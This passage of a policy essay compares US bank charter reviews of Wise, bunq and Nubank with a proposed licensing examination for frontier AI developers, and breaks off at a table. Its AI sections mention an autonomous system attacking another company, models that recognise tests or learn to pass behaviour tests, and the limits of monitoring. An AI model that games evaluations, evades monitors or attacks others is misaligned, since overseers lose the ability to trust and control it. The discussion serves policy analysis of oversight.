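3. **Competence of the managers and board.** The proposed services carried a high risk of money laundering and other illicit finance, and the OCC found that the proposed leaders had shown "a persistent inability" to manage such risks. It also found them insufficiently competent in the rules on fiduciary business.
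4. **Experience with fiduciary services.** Wise US had never provided them, and the organizers, managers and directors had not shown enough experience of their own.

Banks must meet stricter anti-money-laundering requirements than money services businesses such as Wise US. The OCC acknowledged that many applicants face this increase. But as part of the first ground, it found that Wise US had not met the lighter requirements and that nothing in the application supported the view that the new bank would meet the stricter ones.

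Wise failed on ability and relevant experience. It had a bad record of controlling money laundering and no record in fiduciary business, even though it was applying to open a trust bank. None of the grounds concerns dishonesty, capital or expected profits.

The OCC also cited the sponsor rule against Wise in the letter, naming both Wise plc and its American holding company as sponsors. It would therefore not have been enough for the organizers to have clean records, because the bank was meant to be a small part of a large group and to help that group grow. The OCC wanted controls that matched the volume and risk of the whole business.

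Banking Dive also reported that Mike Boush, whom the application named as chief executive, appeared from his LinkedIn page to have left Wise in December 2025, seven months before the decision. The OCC's letter did not name a successor, though Wise may have proposed one. An applicant is supposed to have its chief executive in place early because that person has to carry out the plan.

### Did the consent order decide the case?

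The OCC wrote that enforcement actions of this kind "are important to, but do not ultimately control" its charter decisions. A consent order is therefore not an automatic bar. If it were, the OCC could have refused Wise in July 2025. Instead, it spent another year on the application, during which it conducted a field investigation, collected information from American and other regulators, and reviewed the bank's proposed compliance programme.

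Carl Goss, a former OCC lawyer now at Hunton Andrews Kurth, told Banking Dive that after the order a denial was "pretty much a foregone conclusion". He added that the OCC had to consider how it would look to approve a company with a large, public, multistate order against it. The OCC did not give that reason, but if it mattered, the agency was considering the message to other applicants as well as how this bank would behave.

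Goss's view is compatible with the OCC's, because an order can make approval very unlikely without being legally decisive. Most of the OCC's reasoning here depends on failures that the states had found, although the OCC says it had other evidence of them. Only the lack of fiduciary experience is clearly separate from the order. The OCC did not rank its grounds, so nobody outside the agency can say whether that lack of experience alone would have led to a refusal.

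### Wise's reply

Wise responded on 24 July that the OCC's letter concerned "historical issues" with the original application, which the company had been addressing. It said that since the consent order it had strengthened its American compliance programme, improved its investigations, reports and customer data, and hired more compliance staff. It said it had also made changes in response to the OCC's comments during the review. Banking Dive reported that an analyst at the investment bank William Blair estimated that about one third of Wise's workforce was dedicated to preventing financial crime.

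This complaint has some merit. The period that the states had criticised ended almost three years before the refusal. A company can change a great deal in that time, particularly if it is growing quickly and regulators are asking for progress reports.

Yet the OCC described the deficiencies as existing and the violations as continuing. It had done its own field investigation and had information from other regulators, some of it possibly much more recent. The best public evidence would be a statement from the independent third party that the corrections were complete. Neither the OCC's letter nor Wise's reply mentions one, and Wise was only about halfway through its two years of quarterly reports. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the OCC's account or Wise's was more accurate. A larger compliance staff does not settle the question, because the states had criticised the quality and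 timing of the work.

The disagreement also reflects how the OCC handles applications. It expects an application to stand on its own when filed, and may treat it as withdrawn, or deny it, if the applicant amends it too often or too significantly. A company that has rebuilt its controls during the review may therefore do better to file a new application, even if everything in the amended one is true.

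Wise told the OCC that it would submit a new application for a national trust bank "under a GENIUS Act framework", meaning the federal stablecoin law. It said its original plan was no longer viable anyway, because it depended on a master account at the Federal Reserve, which was generally pausing access for uninsured trust banks. This explains why Wise wants a different plan but does not answer the OCC's objections, none of which concerned access to payments. The OCC expects any later application to address its reasons for refusal, and a stablecoin business would also need anti-money-laundering controls.

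### How well does a record predict conduct?

The Wise case is fairly favourable for predicting future conduct from a past record. The new bank would have served mostly the same customers, with much the same services, under controls taken from the same group. Its anti-money-laundering programme was largely the one Wise US was already running, so the OCC did not have to use an old mistake to predict how a changed company might behave in a new business.

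The kind of failure also matters. Late reports in one bad year might come from a staff shortage or a faulty computer system, either of which a company could fix. Wise US had also been slow to correct problems that examiners and its own auditors had pointed out. That is more worrying, because bank supervision depends on managers acting on what examiners tell them.

A record is much weaker evidence when the people have changed. Suppose Wise replaced its proposed managers, as Goss said he would in its position, and put experienced bank compliance officers in charge. The old record would still be evidence of the group's systems and perhaps its habits, but it would reveal little about the new managers. The OCC would have to weigh their performance at other banks against Wise's performance before they arrived.

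Judging applicants by their records also favours companies that nobody has examined. California had licensed Wise US since October 2016, according to the California DFPI's *Consent Order* (2025), and the states found its failures because they had the power to examine it. The OCC would have had no state order to read about a foreign competitor with equally poor controls but no American licence. The agency reduces this advantage by treating missing experience as a weakness, as it did with Wise's fiduciary services, but it can still hold a known failure against an applicant more easily than one nobody has found.

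No one can check the OCC's prediction about Wise National Trust, because the bank never opened. A mistaken approval becomes public if the bank later fails, but a mistaken refusal is hard to detect because the company can only claim that it would have behaved well. This gives cautious officials some reason to refuse in doubtful cases, although the two dozen approvals in 2026 suggest that other pressures were stronger.

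### Applicants without a record

When a company is new, the OCC can consider the records of the people behind it. An independent group with no existing company behind it can qualify as a sponsor if its members are experienced in banking and have worked well together. The eight researchers who leave a large AI company would be in a similar position, with long careers but no company record. Individual careers are less complete evidence than a company's record, because a manager who did well at a large bank may have depended on controls that other people built.

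The OCC can then limit how much depends on its guess. It can ask for more capital, require a parent company to promise support, or impose three-year conditions like those it placed on Augustus and Erebor. The OCC's reason for these conditions is that new banks are more likely than established ones to fail or run into serious trouble in a downturn, and may need several years to become stable. Examiners use those years to collect the record that the bank lacked when it applied.

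The OCC can also refuse an application, as it did with Wise and bunq, and it criticised the proposed management of both. Applicants can respond to such criticism by hiring, and Pizzolato expects financial technology companies to recruit compliance experts from banks. Wise could probably fill its gap in fiduciary experience this way within a few months. The money-laundering findings will take longer to overcome, because the OCC wants better controls across the whole group and new staff will need time to show that they can keep those controls working.

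## The business plan, expected profits and starting capital

Honest and experienced people can still open a bank that loses money every year. The OCC therefore also asks whether a proposed bank has enough capital for its planned business, and whether it "can reasonably be expected to achieve and maintain profitability". Organizers must answer both questions in their business plan. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after it refused Wise, the OCC refused bunq US Bank, in large part because it found the organizers' answers unconvincing.

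### What the plan must contain

A business plan covers the bank's first three years, or longer if the organizers expect stable profits to take longer. The FDIC's *Applying for Deposit Insurance* (2019), a handbook for organizers, asks for sections on the business, marketing, management, records and controls, and finances. The organizers have to identify their customers and competitors and explain how the bank will compete and earn a reasonable return. They also explain how the directors will notice and respond if the bank drifts from the plan.

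The financial projections begin with a balance sheet for opening day and continue quarter by quarter for three years. Each balance sheet lists what the bank would own, mainly loans and securities, and what it would owe, mainly deposits. The income statements show whether interest and fees would cover costs and loan losses, and a third set of tables shows how much capital would remain. The organizers must disclose every assumption behind these figures, including the interest rates they expect, and discuss any market studies that support their growth forecasts.

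They then rerun the projections under worse conditions, such as unfavorable interest rates, higher operating or marketing costs, or faster or slower growth than planned. The FDIC calls this a sensitivity analysis. Fast growth can cause trouble because each new loan needs capital behind it. The results show how much money the managers would have left to carry out their alternative business strategy. The FDIC expects a bank with a narrow range of products to define its fallback options clearly, which may include closing the bank.

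### How the OCC tests the assumptions

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the OCC reviews all projections for reasonable assumptions and for consistency with the rest of the plan. Inconsistency is easier to spot because an examiner can find it without judging the business idea. For example, an examiner can object if the organizers forecast 200,000 customers in the first year but budget for a support staff of six.

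To judge whether an assumption is reasonable, examiners need a benchmark, usually the experience of similar banks. The FDIC, for example, expects a new bank to budget as much for marketing as other banks in its market have needed to win a similar share of loans and deposits. The OCC warns in its manual that banks relying heavily on digital channels may underestimate their marketing and operating costs. A bank without branches saves on rent but may have to spend heavily on advertising to become known.

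The OCC's rule sets no deadline for reaching profitability and no target return, whereas the FDIC normally looks for adequate profits within three years. The OCC has published little about how it applies its test to successful applicants. SEON's *The OCC Only Explains Itself When It Says No*, a commentary from a seller of fraud-prevention software, identifies only one 2026 approval in which the OCC explicitly found that the applicant met the profitability requirement. The applicant was Connectia Trust, an uninsured trust bank, and four commenters had challenged its application.

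The OCC may let strength in one area offset weakness in another, so a group entering an unfamiliar market might compensate with more capital. The group and its plan must be stronger where the local economy is weak or competition is intense. But some weaknesses are serious enough on their own for the OCC to deny an application, and the regulation gives unrealistic earnings prospects as an example.

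Weak earnings prospects are hard to offset because earnings determine how long the capital will last. Extra capital can cover a shortfall if the forecast is uncertain within known limits. It helps much less when the organizers cannot support the forecast at all, because nobody then knows how much extra to require.

### What starting capital is for

A bank does not have to repay the money its shareholders put in, so this capital can absorb losses. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans and other assets, funded with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. It can lose $8 before it owes its depositors more than it owns. The leverage ratio measures capital as a share of assets, which is 8 percent here.

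A new bank also needs capital to cover its operating costs. It usually loses money at first because it pays for staff, computer systems and advertising before its loans earn enough to cover them. In its *Capital Requirements* guidance, the Federal Reserve advises that starting capital should be large enough to cover these losses until the bank reaches a sustainable size. The OCC adds that the money raised should also pay for organizing the bank, let it compete effectively and leave a reserve for unexpected needs.

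When the OCC sets a new bank's starting capital, it counts only what is left after organizing costs. The founders pay lawyers, consultants, recruiters and software suppliers before the bank opens, and they often charge these bills to its capital. That money is spent by opening day, so it cannot absorb loan losses. If the OCC counted the gross amount, two banks that had each raised $50 million would look equally strong even if one had spent $2 million on getting started and the other $15 million.

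The OCC and the FDIC set a new bank's starting capital according to its business plan, and neither has a minimum dollar amount for all new banks. They ask for more capital if the bank has an unusual or narrow range of products, or an untested strategy. A community bank that offers ordinary loans in a small area with little competition would generally not need more than the standard capital ratio.

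### A worked example

Suppose a proposed bank expects to have $600 million in assets at the end of its third year and to have lost $20 million by then. Organizing it costs $5 million. If it must hold capital equal to 8 percent of its assets, the founders can work out how much to raise:

- capital required at the end of year three: 8 percent of $600 million, or $48 million;
- losses over the three years: $20 million;
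- organizing costs: $5 million;
- total to raise: $73 million.

The bank opens with $68 million after paying its organizing costs, and three years of losses reduce this to the required $48 million. The ratio must hold throughout the three years, so an examiner would check every quarter of the projections.

The OCC and the FDIC still generally set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent for new banks, although the Federal Reserve's guidance gives a range of 8 to 9 percent. Two regulatory changes in 2026 did not alter that minimum. In April the OCC (2026) and the other federal bank regulators cut the "community bank leverage ratio" from 9 to 8 percent, but that ratio is part of an optional, simpler way for community banks to measure their capital. In August the FDIC split its review of deposit insurance applications into two phases, but Davis Polk's *FDIC announces new review process for deposit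 insurance applications* (2026), a law firm's briefing, found no loosening of the agency's standards for judging them.

Founders of a digital bank should probably plan for more than 8 percent, as Augustus and Erebor had to. The OCC's *Conditional Approval #1362* (2026), a letter of 29 January, required Nubank, N.A., the proposed American bank of a large Latin American digital banking group, to maintain a ratio of 11 percent. With the same forecasts, the higher ratios would change the sum as follows.

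| Required ratio | Capital needed at end of year three | Total to raise | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $48 million | $73 million | General minimum |
| 10% | $60 million | $85 million | Augustus |
| 11% | $66 million | $91 million | Nubank |
| 12% | $72 million | $97 million | Erebor |

A mistaken forecast can matter as much as a higher capital ratio. Suppose the bank carries an average of $200 million in credit card loans and expects to lose 3 percent of them each year. If it loses 5 percent instead, it loses an extra $12 million over three years. If it had raised $73 million at the start, it would have only $36 million of capital left, or 6 percent of its assets. The owners would have to raise another $12 million or shrink the bank by a quarter, to $450 million in assets.

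Organizers might not find investors willing to rescue a bank that had just missed its forecast, so the FDIC tells them not to assume any new capital during the first three years. They have to raise all the capital for those years before opening, when the bank has hardly any loans for it to back.

Small banks consider this too demanding. In *De Novo Community Bank Formation*, the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade association, objects that a bank needs capital on its first day equal to 8 percent of the assets it expects three years later. ICBA proposes requiring 6 percent at opening, 7 percent from the start of the second year and 8 percent from the start of the third. A bank with early losses needs even more than 8 percent under the current rule. In the example, the $68 million is more than 11 percent of year-three assets.

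The bank would still need the same capital at the end of year three under the proposal, so its founders could start with less only if regulators let them count on raising the rest later. That may be reasonable for a small bank whose local investors have committed to contribute again, but not for one whose only plan is to look for new investors once it has grown.

### Why the OCC refused bunq

Bunq is a Dutch digital bank that opened in 2015. Its majority owner, Ali Niknam, wanted to open a separate bank in New York under a new American holding company. The bank would have offered deposit accounts and unsecured credit cards through four subscription plans, from a free tier to paid tiers with more features. It expected to earn most of its money from monthly fees and from the charges that merchants' banks pay on card purchases.

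*Corporate Decision #1384* (2026), the OCC's refusal letter, lists capital as the application's first deficiency. The application proposed $50 million from Niknam's personal holdings. The OCC later received information indicating that the money would come from a dividend the Dutch bank would pay him. It asked about this in writing and in interviews, but the organizers never gave a clear account or showed that the money would be available from any of the sources they named.

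The source of the starting capital matters because an examiner can verify cash in an account, but a future dividend depends on the company that pays it. The Dutch bank's profits had fallen as interest rates declined in 2024 and 2025. A large dividend would also have taken money out of that bank to start another. The OCC could still have accepted the plan, but it would have needed evidence that the Dutch bank could afford the payment.

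During the review, the organizers submitted new projections with starting capital of $58.3 million. They did not explain what had changed, which assumptions they had used or where the additional $8.3 million would come from. Although an increase would normally help an application, the OCC could not tell whether the new figure reflected a better estimate of the risks. Skadden's *Bank Charter Update* (2026), another law firm's briefing, advises applicants that regulators, even if open to new kinds of bank, expect credible financial support at the time of filing.

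The OCC also rejected the forecast of loan losses. Bunq had based its expected rate of late payment on the Dutch bank's projections for Europe, where it offers credit cards secured by the customer's money or other property. The cards planned for the United States were unsecured, so the bank would have had nothing to seize if a customer stopped paying. The proposed allowance for credit losses (the amount set aside for loans the bank expects not to recover) was lower than at other credit card banks the OCC supervised. The organizers later raised it but provided no analysis to support the new figure, and the OCC still found their assumptions "not credible based on peer analysis".

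This comparison is sensible, but it has limits. A new lender might have lower losses than its peers because it chooses safer customers, and it should be able to win approval if it can prove that. According to the OCC, bunq did not offer such proof. But the agency did not publish bunq's loss rate or those of the other banks, so outsiders cannot judge how far apart they were.

The OCC also found that the organizers had not budgeted for the marketing they would probably need to compete with established card companies, since few Americans had heard of bunq. It doubted that subscriptions could sustain the business. The Dutch bank had its first full year of profit in 2023, eight years after it opened, and the OCC attributed that profit largely to changes in European interest rates.

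None of the proposed managers, organizers or directors had experience with unsecured credit cards, the bank's main credit product. The proposed chief executive knew little about American banking law, planned to work part-time and would have spent most of the year outside the United States. The FDIC's handbook calls for a full-time chief executive. The OCC mentioned the part-time role in its description of the proposal, but it based its formal finding against management on the lack of relevant knowledge and experience.

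The OCC cited bunq's weak loss forecast in three of its five grounds for refusal, finding that the bank had insufficient capital, could not be expected to stay profitable, and would not be safe and sound. It also counted the managers' inexperience with credit cards under both management and profitability, so the five grounds do not represent five separate mistakes.

### Inconsistent answers as a question of character

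The OCC may also consider the factors in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, including the "general character and fitness" of a bank's management. It judged bunq's managers unfavourably because of "transparency concerns regarding inconsistencies" in what they had told the agency. The OCC did not accuse anyone of lying or list the inconsistent statements, but the changing account of where the capital would come from seems the most likely example.

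Financing plans can change for innocent reasons. An owner might decide during the review that a dividend would be cheaper than selling investments, and he could then explain the change and supply the documents. Examiners have reason to worry when they ask repeatedly and do not get a consistent answer, because they will depend on the same managers for accurate reports after the bank opens. The OCC made no comparable finding about Wise's managers.

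Bunq's structure also worked against it. The OCC did not assess a sponsor's resources and record, because the American holding company was not yet operating. But it did consider the Dutch bank's history when it judged the new bank's safety, because the two had similar plans and the same controlling owner. As a result, the Dutch bank's uneven profits counted against Bunq, and it got little credit for owning a working bank in Europe.

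### How Nubank's application differed

Nubank also applied for a full-service, insured national bank that would be foreign-controlled and serve customers mainly electronically. The OCC conditionally approved Nubank's application six months before it refused bunq's. Nubank must have at least $504 million in capital after organizing and preopening costs, almost nine times bunq's revised figure.

The $504 million is not a minimum for every foreign digital bank. At Nubank's required ratio of 11 percent, that amount would support almost $4.6 billion in assets, before any losses. Bunq's $58.3 million would support about $730 million at the 8 percent minimum. Nubank was probably planning a much larger bank, although its projections are not public.

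Augustus's minimum of $52.5 million is a better comparison because it is close to what bunq proposed. A bank can therefore open with about $50 million if that amount fits its plan and the organizers can show where the money will come from. Erebor needed much more. Orrick's *FDIC approves bank charter for new tech bank* (2025), which describes the FDIC's order without naming the bank, gives a minimum of $276 million.

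Nubank's group had far more money behind it than bunq's organizers could show. American Banker's *Nubank receives conditional OCC approval for US charter* reported that the group managed $38.8 billion in deposits and $30.4 billion in credit. The OCC did not object to Nubank's proposed chief executive, chief risk officer or chief credit officer. It required Nubank to raise its capital as described in the application unless the OCC agreed in writing to a change, whereas bunq had not settled on one way of raising its capital.

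Foreign control was not an obstacle for Nubank. The OCC waived the residency requirement for four of Nubank's five directors and the citizenship requirement for two. Bunq had asked for similar waivers, but the OCC refused its charter and so did not need to decide on them.

The OCC did not explain in its letter why it found Nubank's plan or profits convincing, which weakens the comparison. Examiners may have raised serious doubts in private that Nubank resolved. Some background checks were unfinished when the OCC approved Nubank. One commenter had also pointed to a news report about an investigation and a lawsuit over the group's credit practices in Brazil, but the OCC found that the comment raised no significant concern.

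### Should officials judge business ideas?

The profitability test makes officials judge whether a business will work. Unlike the investors who normally make that judgment, examiners don't risk their own money on the forecast. Examiners also rely on comparisons with existing banks, which puts anyone with a new kind of product at a disadvantage. Even before the 2026 refusals, *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) described applicants as facing long odds and a complex process involving several agencies.

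Bunq's history gives the critics some support. The Dutch bank was still unprofitable in 2018 and would have failed the FDIC's usual three-year standard, but it survived and eventually made money. The OCC could reply that Bunq needed a favourable change in interest rates to become profitable, and that a regulator should not approve a bank in the hope that rates will change.

The main argument for the test is that investors do not bear all the losses when a bank fails. If the bank in the worked example had $48 million of capital and lost $70 million, its shareholders would lose all their capital, and the remaining $22 million would fall on the deposit insurance fund and any uninsured creditors. If the bank's risky plan succeeded instead, the shareholders would keep the profits. Their willingness to invest is therefore weak evidence that the plan is safe for everyone else, and insured depositors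 have little reason to check it.

This argument is a convincing reason to ask how large the losses could be and who would pay them, but a less convincing reason to ask whether subscriptions are a good way to sell bank accounts. But the two questions are hard to separate, because no amount of capital will last in a bank that never makes a profit. The OCC already allows for some uncertainty by requiring more capital for an unproven strategy. That seems better than refusing every plan that examiners doubt, provided the organizers can say what would have to go wrong for the money to run out.

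Federal law does not require the OCC to consider whether a community needs a new national bank or whether the bank would unduly harm existing local lenders, though the OCC must consider both for a new federal savings association, which specializes in home lending. The founders of a national bank can therefore propose to compete directly with a nearby bank, as long as they can show that theirs is likely to survive.

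The case for the test is weaker for uninsured trust banks because they put no insured deposits at risk, although customers could still face delay and expense in recovering their property if a bank failed. It is weaker still for AI developers, because profitability would not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and losses of billions of dollars may harm only its investors. Examiners would instead look at a developer's finances because a company running out of money may cut spending on security and testing first.

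## What an entry examination of a new AI developer would ask

Suppose the eight researchers' company has grown to 80 staff and $3 billion in committed funding, and plans to train a frontier model within 18 months. It has not yet trained any model, and an examiner has to decide whether it may start. None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would create an examination like this. The one below is modeled on the bank rules, with existing AI laws and proposals as a guide to what an examiner could reasonably demand.

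The banking criteria of competence, past conduct, source of funding and a detailed plan apply to AI developers almost unchanged. Profitability and starting capital, which are required to keep a company's failure from hurting other people, do not carry over, so an AI regulator would have to serve that purpose by other means. Safe operation is the hardest criterion to adapt, because there is no agreed way to measure the safety of a system that the company has not yet built.

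### What developers already have to disclose

Three states require AI developers to describe their safety practices in writing. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law also extends protections for whistleblowers.

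California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a "large" developer's framework to describe how the company defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses models against them, and reduces the risk. The section also requires the company to follow its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's state-chartered banks, will have broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

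The New York law also requires a filing similar to the first page of a charter application, though it registers developers rather than licensing their entry. A large developer must file this disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement should identify the company and, if it is privately or closely held, give information about its owners. Large developers also share the department's costs.

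Illinois has enacted the third law, SB 315. In June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation that would build on all three laws, which it describes as sharing common requirements. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through that proposal provision by provision.

Most of the duties in the California and New York laws fall on large developers, a class that depends on revenue, so they would not apply to the applicant until it had substantial sales. The laws are still useful evidence for an entry examination, because if an established developer can put its thresholds, tests and safeguards in writing, a new one can at least produce a draft.

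ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from August 2026, is more demanding. Each developer's framework would have to cover five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- the automation of AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of human control.

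For each danger, the developer would explain how it tests for it, why those tests are sufficient, which results would require it to act, and when it would notify federal authorities. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI finds that state law lacks the second check.

ARI wants the government to examine each covered developer "from the outset". But a company is covered only after it has begun training a model intended to use at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training within a year. Its first examination would therefore come partway through its first large training run. An entry licence would require an examination earlier, when examiners could assess only the company's staff, documents and funding.

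### The people

On its first day, the company could file the same personal material as a bank's organizers do: employment histories, financial reports and fingerprints for the founders, directors and main owners. It could add a list of everyone who would be able to start or stop a training run or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it elsewhere). Under ARI's proposal, each developer must name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. An entry examiner could require that name on the first day and treat a vacancy as seriously as the OCC treats a missing chief executive.

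The examiner would check most of this through interviews. A safety officer who wrote the framework should be able to explain why a threshold is set where it is and what would happen if a test crossed it outside working hours. A head of security should know how many people could copy the weights without a colleague noticing. Bank examiners ask the same kind of questions about loan projections.

Building a powerful model and containing one are different skills, so an examiner would need to assess competence in each. Several of the founders may have trained frontier models at their old employer while separate teams handled security and tested for dangerous capabilities. Those founders would resemble Wise's organizers, who lacked fiduciary experience. Like Wise, they could hire people with the missing experience, although few people have secured a frontier model.

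Past conduct would be harder to check than in banking. A bank examiner can read years of examination reports and consent orders about an applicant's earlier companies, but American regulators have not routinely examined AI developers. The founders' former employer knows a lot about them but will soon be their competitor. Incident reports under the new state laws will help somewhat as they accumulate. According to Morrison Foerster, a report in New York must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a model was involved. An examiner could not tell from these items which manager had ignored a warning.

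An examiner could justify refusing a license if a founder had concealed a serious incident from an earlier employer or a regulator, or had made a false statement in the application. Refusal would also be reasonable if nobody in the company had relevant security or testing experience and it had no credible plan to hire someone who did. A founder's public quarrel with a former employer about safety should not count against the application, since the regulator cannot easily tell who was right and might punish people for raising concerns.

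### The plan

The OCC's requirement that bank applicants be specific would also work well for AI developers. The company could state how many chips it will use and where they are, how large the training run will be, who will have access to the unfinished model, and whether it will use the model to speed up its own research. It could also say whether it intends to sell access or publish the weights. Publishing matters most because the company could not take the weights back.

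An examiner could check some of this with arithmetic. Suppose the plan calls for 50,000 rented chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company expects to get 40 percent of that in practice. The cluster would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ in a 90-day run. If the company promised a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the run would take about 580 days, which is longer than the 18 months it has scheduled. The examiner would ask whether the forecast is wrong or the company has a second source of computing power that it has not mentioned.

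A bank can describe a current account exactly because thousands of banks already offer one, but an AI developer's founders will learn during training which methods work. If a regulator held them to a particular design, the main result would be paperwork. It would do better to limit the project by fixing the maximum size of the training run, the permitted uses, who has access, when tests take place and which results would stop the work. ARI would also require each framework to contain conditions for stopping development or deployment.

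These commitments would do little good if the company could drop them after approval. According to ARI, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. The OCC addresses the same problem with the business plan condition it placed on Augustus and Erebor, which requires 60 days' notice, but that is a long time in AI research. Under ARI's faster model, developers would report material changes in the automation of their research within four business days, but they would not need to wait for a reply. A regulator might reasonably accept quick notice for most changes and require prior consent only for a larger run, wider access or a weaker safeguard.

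Grounds for refusal would include a plan that contradicts itself, a framework without stopping conditions, and a framework copied from a large laboratory by people who cannot explain it. The examiner could compare the applicant's framework with those that established developers have published, much as the OCC compared bunq's expected loan losses with those of other banks. The comparison would show whether the applicant's tests are less thorough than usual, but not whether the usual tests are good enough.

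### The money

The examiner would first ask how much of the $3 billion is in the bank, because "committed" funding may be a promise of future payments. Some of it might arrive only when the company reaches a target, and some might be credit with a cloud computing supplier, which could pay for chips but not for a security engineer. The company could file its investment contracts, bank statements and a full list of owners, and the examiner could confirm them with the investors.

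The contracts would also show what the investors expect in return. If $1 billion depended on releasing a model by a certain date, the managers would have a strong reason to shorten their tests as that date approached. An AI examiner could ask the company to renegotiate such a term before approval.

A regulator would be justified in refusing a license if the company could not say where its money came from, hid an owner, or changed what it had said without explaining why, as bunq did. Up to this point, the bank test needs almost no change to work for AI developers.

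The examiner needs to know what would happen to the model if the company failed, but not whether the company will ever make money. A bankrupt developer might dismiss its security staff while the weights were still on its servers, and its creditors might want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. The closest equivalent to a bank's starting capital would be a fund that the developer could use only for security, testing and orderly closure.

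Suppose the company rents its 50,000 chips for all 18 months at $3 an hour each, which costs about $2 billion. It expects to spend another $400 million on everything else, leaving $600 million of its funding. Security and testing cost $10 million a month. If the regulator required the company to set aside enough to continue both for a year after its other money ran out, plus $60 million for closing down, the fund would need $180 million.

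The company seems to have more than three times the $180 million the fund needs, but if computing costs 25 percent more than planned, the extra $500 million would leave only $100 million, $80 million too little. The examiner should therefore ask the company to put the $180 million in a separate account before training starts, because a general assurance that it has plenty of money would not hold if costs overran, which is when the fund would be needed.

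This fund would do less than bank capital does, because it would pay only for precautions and would not absorb losses. It would be far too small to cover the damage from a serious attack or accident, so the regulator would need to rely on insurance or legal liability for that. Its size would also be partly a guess, because frontier developers have no history comparable to the many years of bank failures that regulators can draw on when they set a capital ratio.

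### The controls

Like a new bank's, the company's controls would exist only as written plans when it applied. It could file its access rules, its incident-reporting procedure, its plan for monitoring AI systems working inside the company, and its process for staff to raise concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier version of New York's law would have required a published protocol with protections against unauthorized access and misuse, so asking for written security plans is not a new idea.

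There is a good argument for inspecting controls before training instead of waiting for a finished model. In an incident that became public in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo sells monitoring software and tests models for deceptive behaviour as an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

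An examiner could run several tests in the second stage of approval, once the computing cluster was ready. Independent specialists could try to break in, as they must at Augustus before it opens. The examiner could order the company, without warning, to halt a small trial run, and could time how long it took. The company could also rehearse its entire procedure on a model that someone else has already published, by testing the model, sending the results to the safety officer, and triggering a false alarm to see who responds.

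Such a rehearsal would expose missing permissions, alarms that failed to sound and managers who did not know they were on duty. It would be much weaker evidence that the monitors could catch a more capable model, particularly one that could recognise a test.

At the first stage, an examiner could refuse a company in which only the chief executive had authority to stop a run. At the second, a failed break-in test would normally justify a delay, because the company could fix the fault and try again. Refusal would make sense if the company repeatedly failed to fix problems the examiners found. Such repeated failure was also the most worrying part of Wise's record.

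### Safe operation has no agreed measure

The OCC considers a risk acceptable only if the bank, among other things, identifies and measures it. An AI developer can identify the risk that its model will escape human control, since every serious framework mentions it, but cannot meet the measurement requirement. Khan finds no accepted way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even cyber and biological capabilities, which have been tested for longer, lack agreed evaluation methods.

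Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that although companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She and Khan mainly discuss companies that already have models to test, whereas the applicant has none. The planned size of its training run is only a rough guide to its model's abilities, because ARI expects better methods to let smaller runs match today's largest models.

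Nobody can apply the criterion on safety forecasts. If the regulator treated an unsupported safety forecast as the OCC treated bunq's unsupported loss forecast, it would have to refuse every applicant, including the largest laboratories. If it dropped the question, it would examine the rest of the company but not the danger that was the main reason for requiring a licence.

A more workable answer is to approve the start of training and set points at which the company must stop and test. The licence would specify which results would keep training stopped. This postpones the judgement until there is something to examine, but it also turns part of the entry licence into supervision. The company's 50,000 chips cost $3.6 million a day whether or not they are training anything, so a two-week pause would cost about $50 million, and the managers would have a reason to dispute any result that prolonged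 it. The pauses would also help only as far as the tests were informative, which Cotra doubts.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun an experiment that resembles bank examination. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

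The terms vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's position at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the fullest accounts are the evaluators' own, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. The table compares three of these arrangements with the OCC's field investigation.

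| | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
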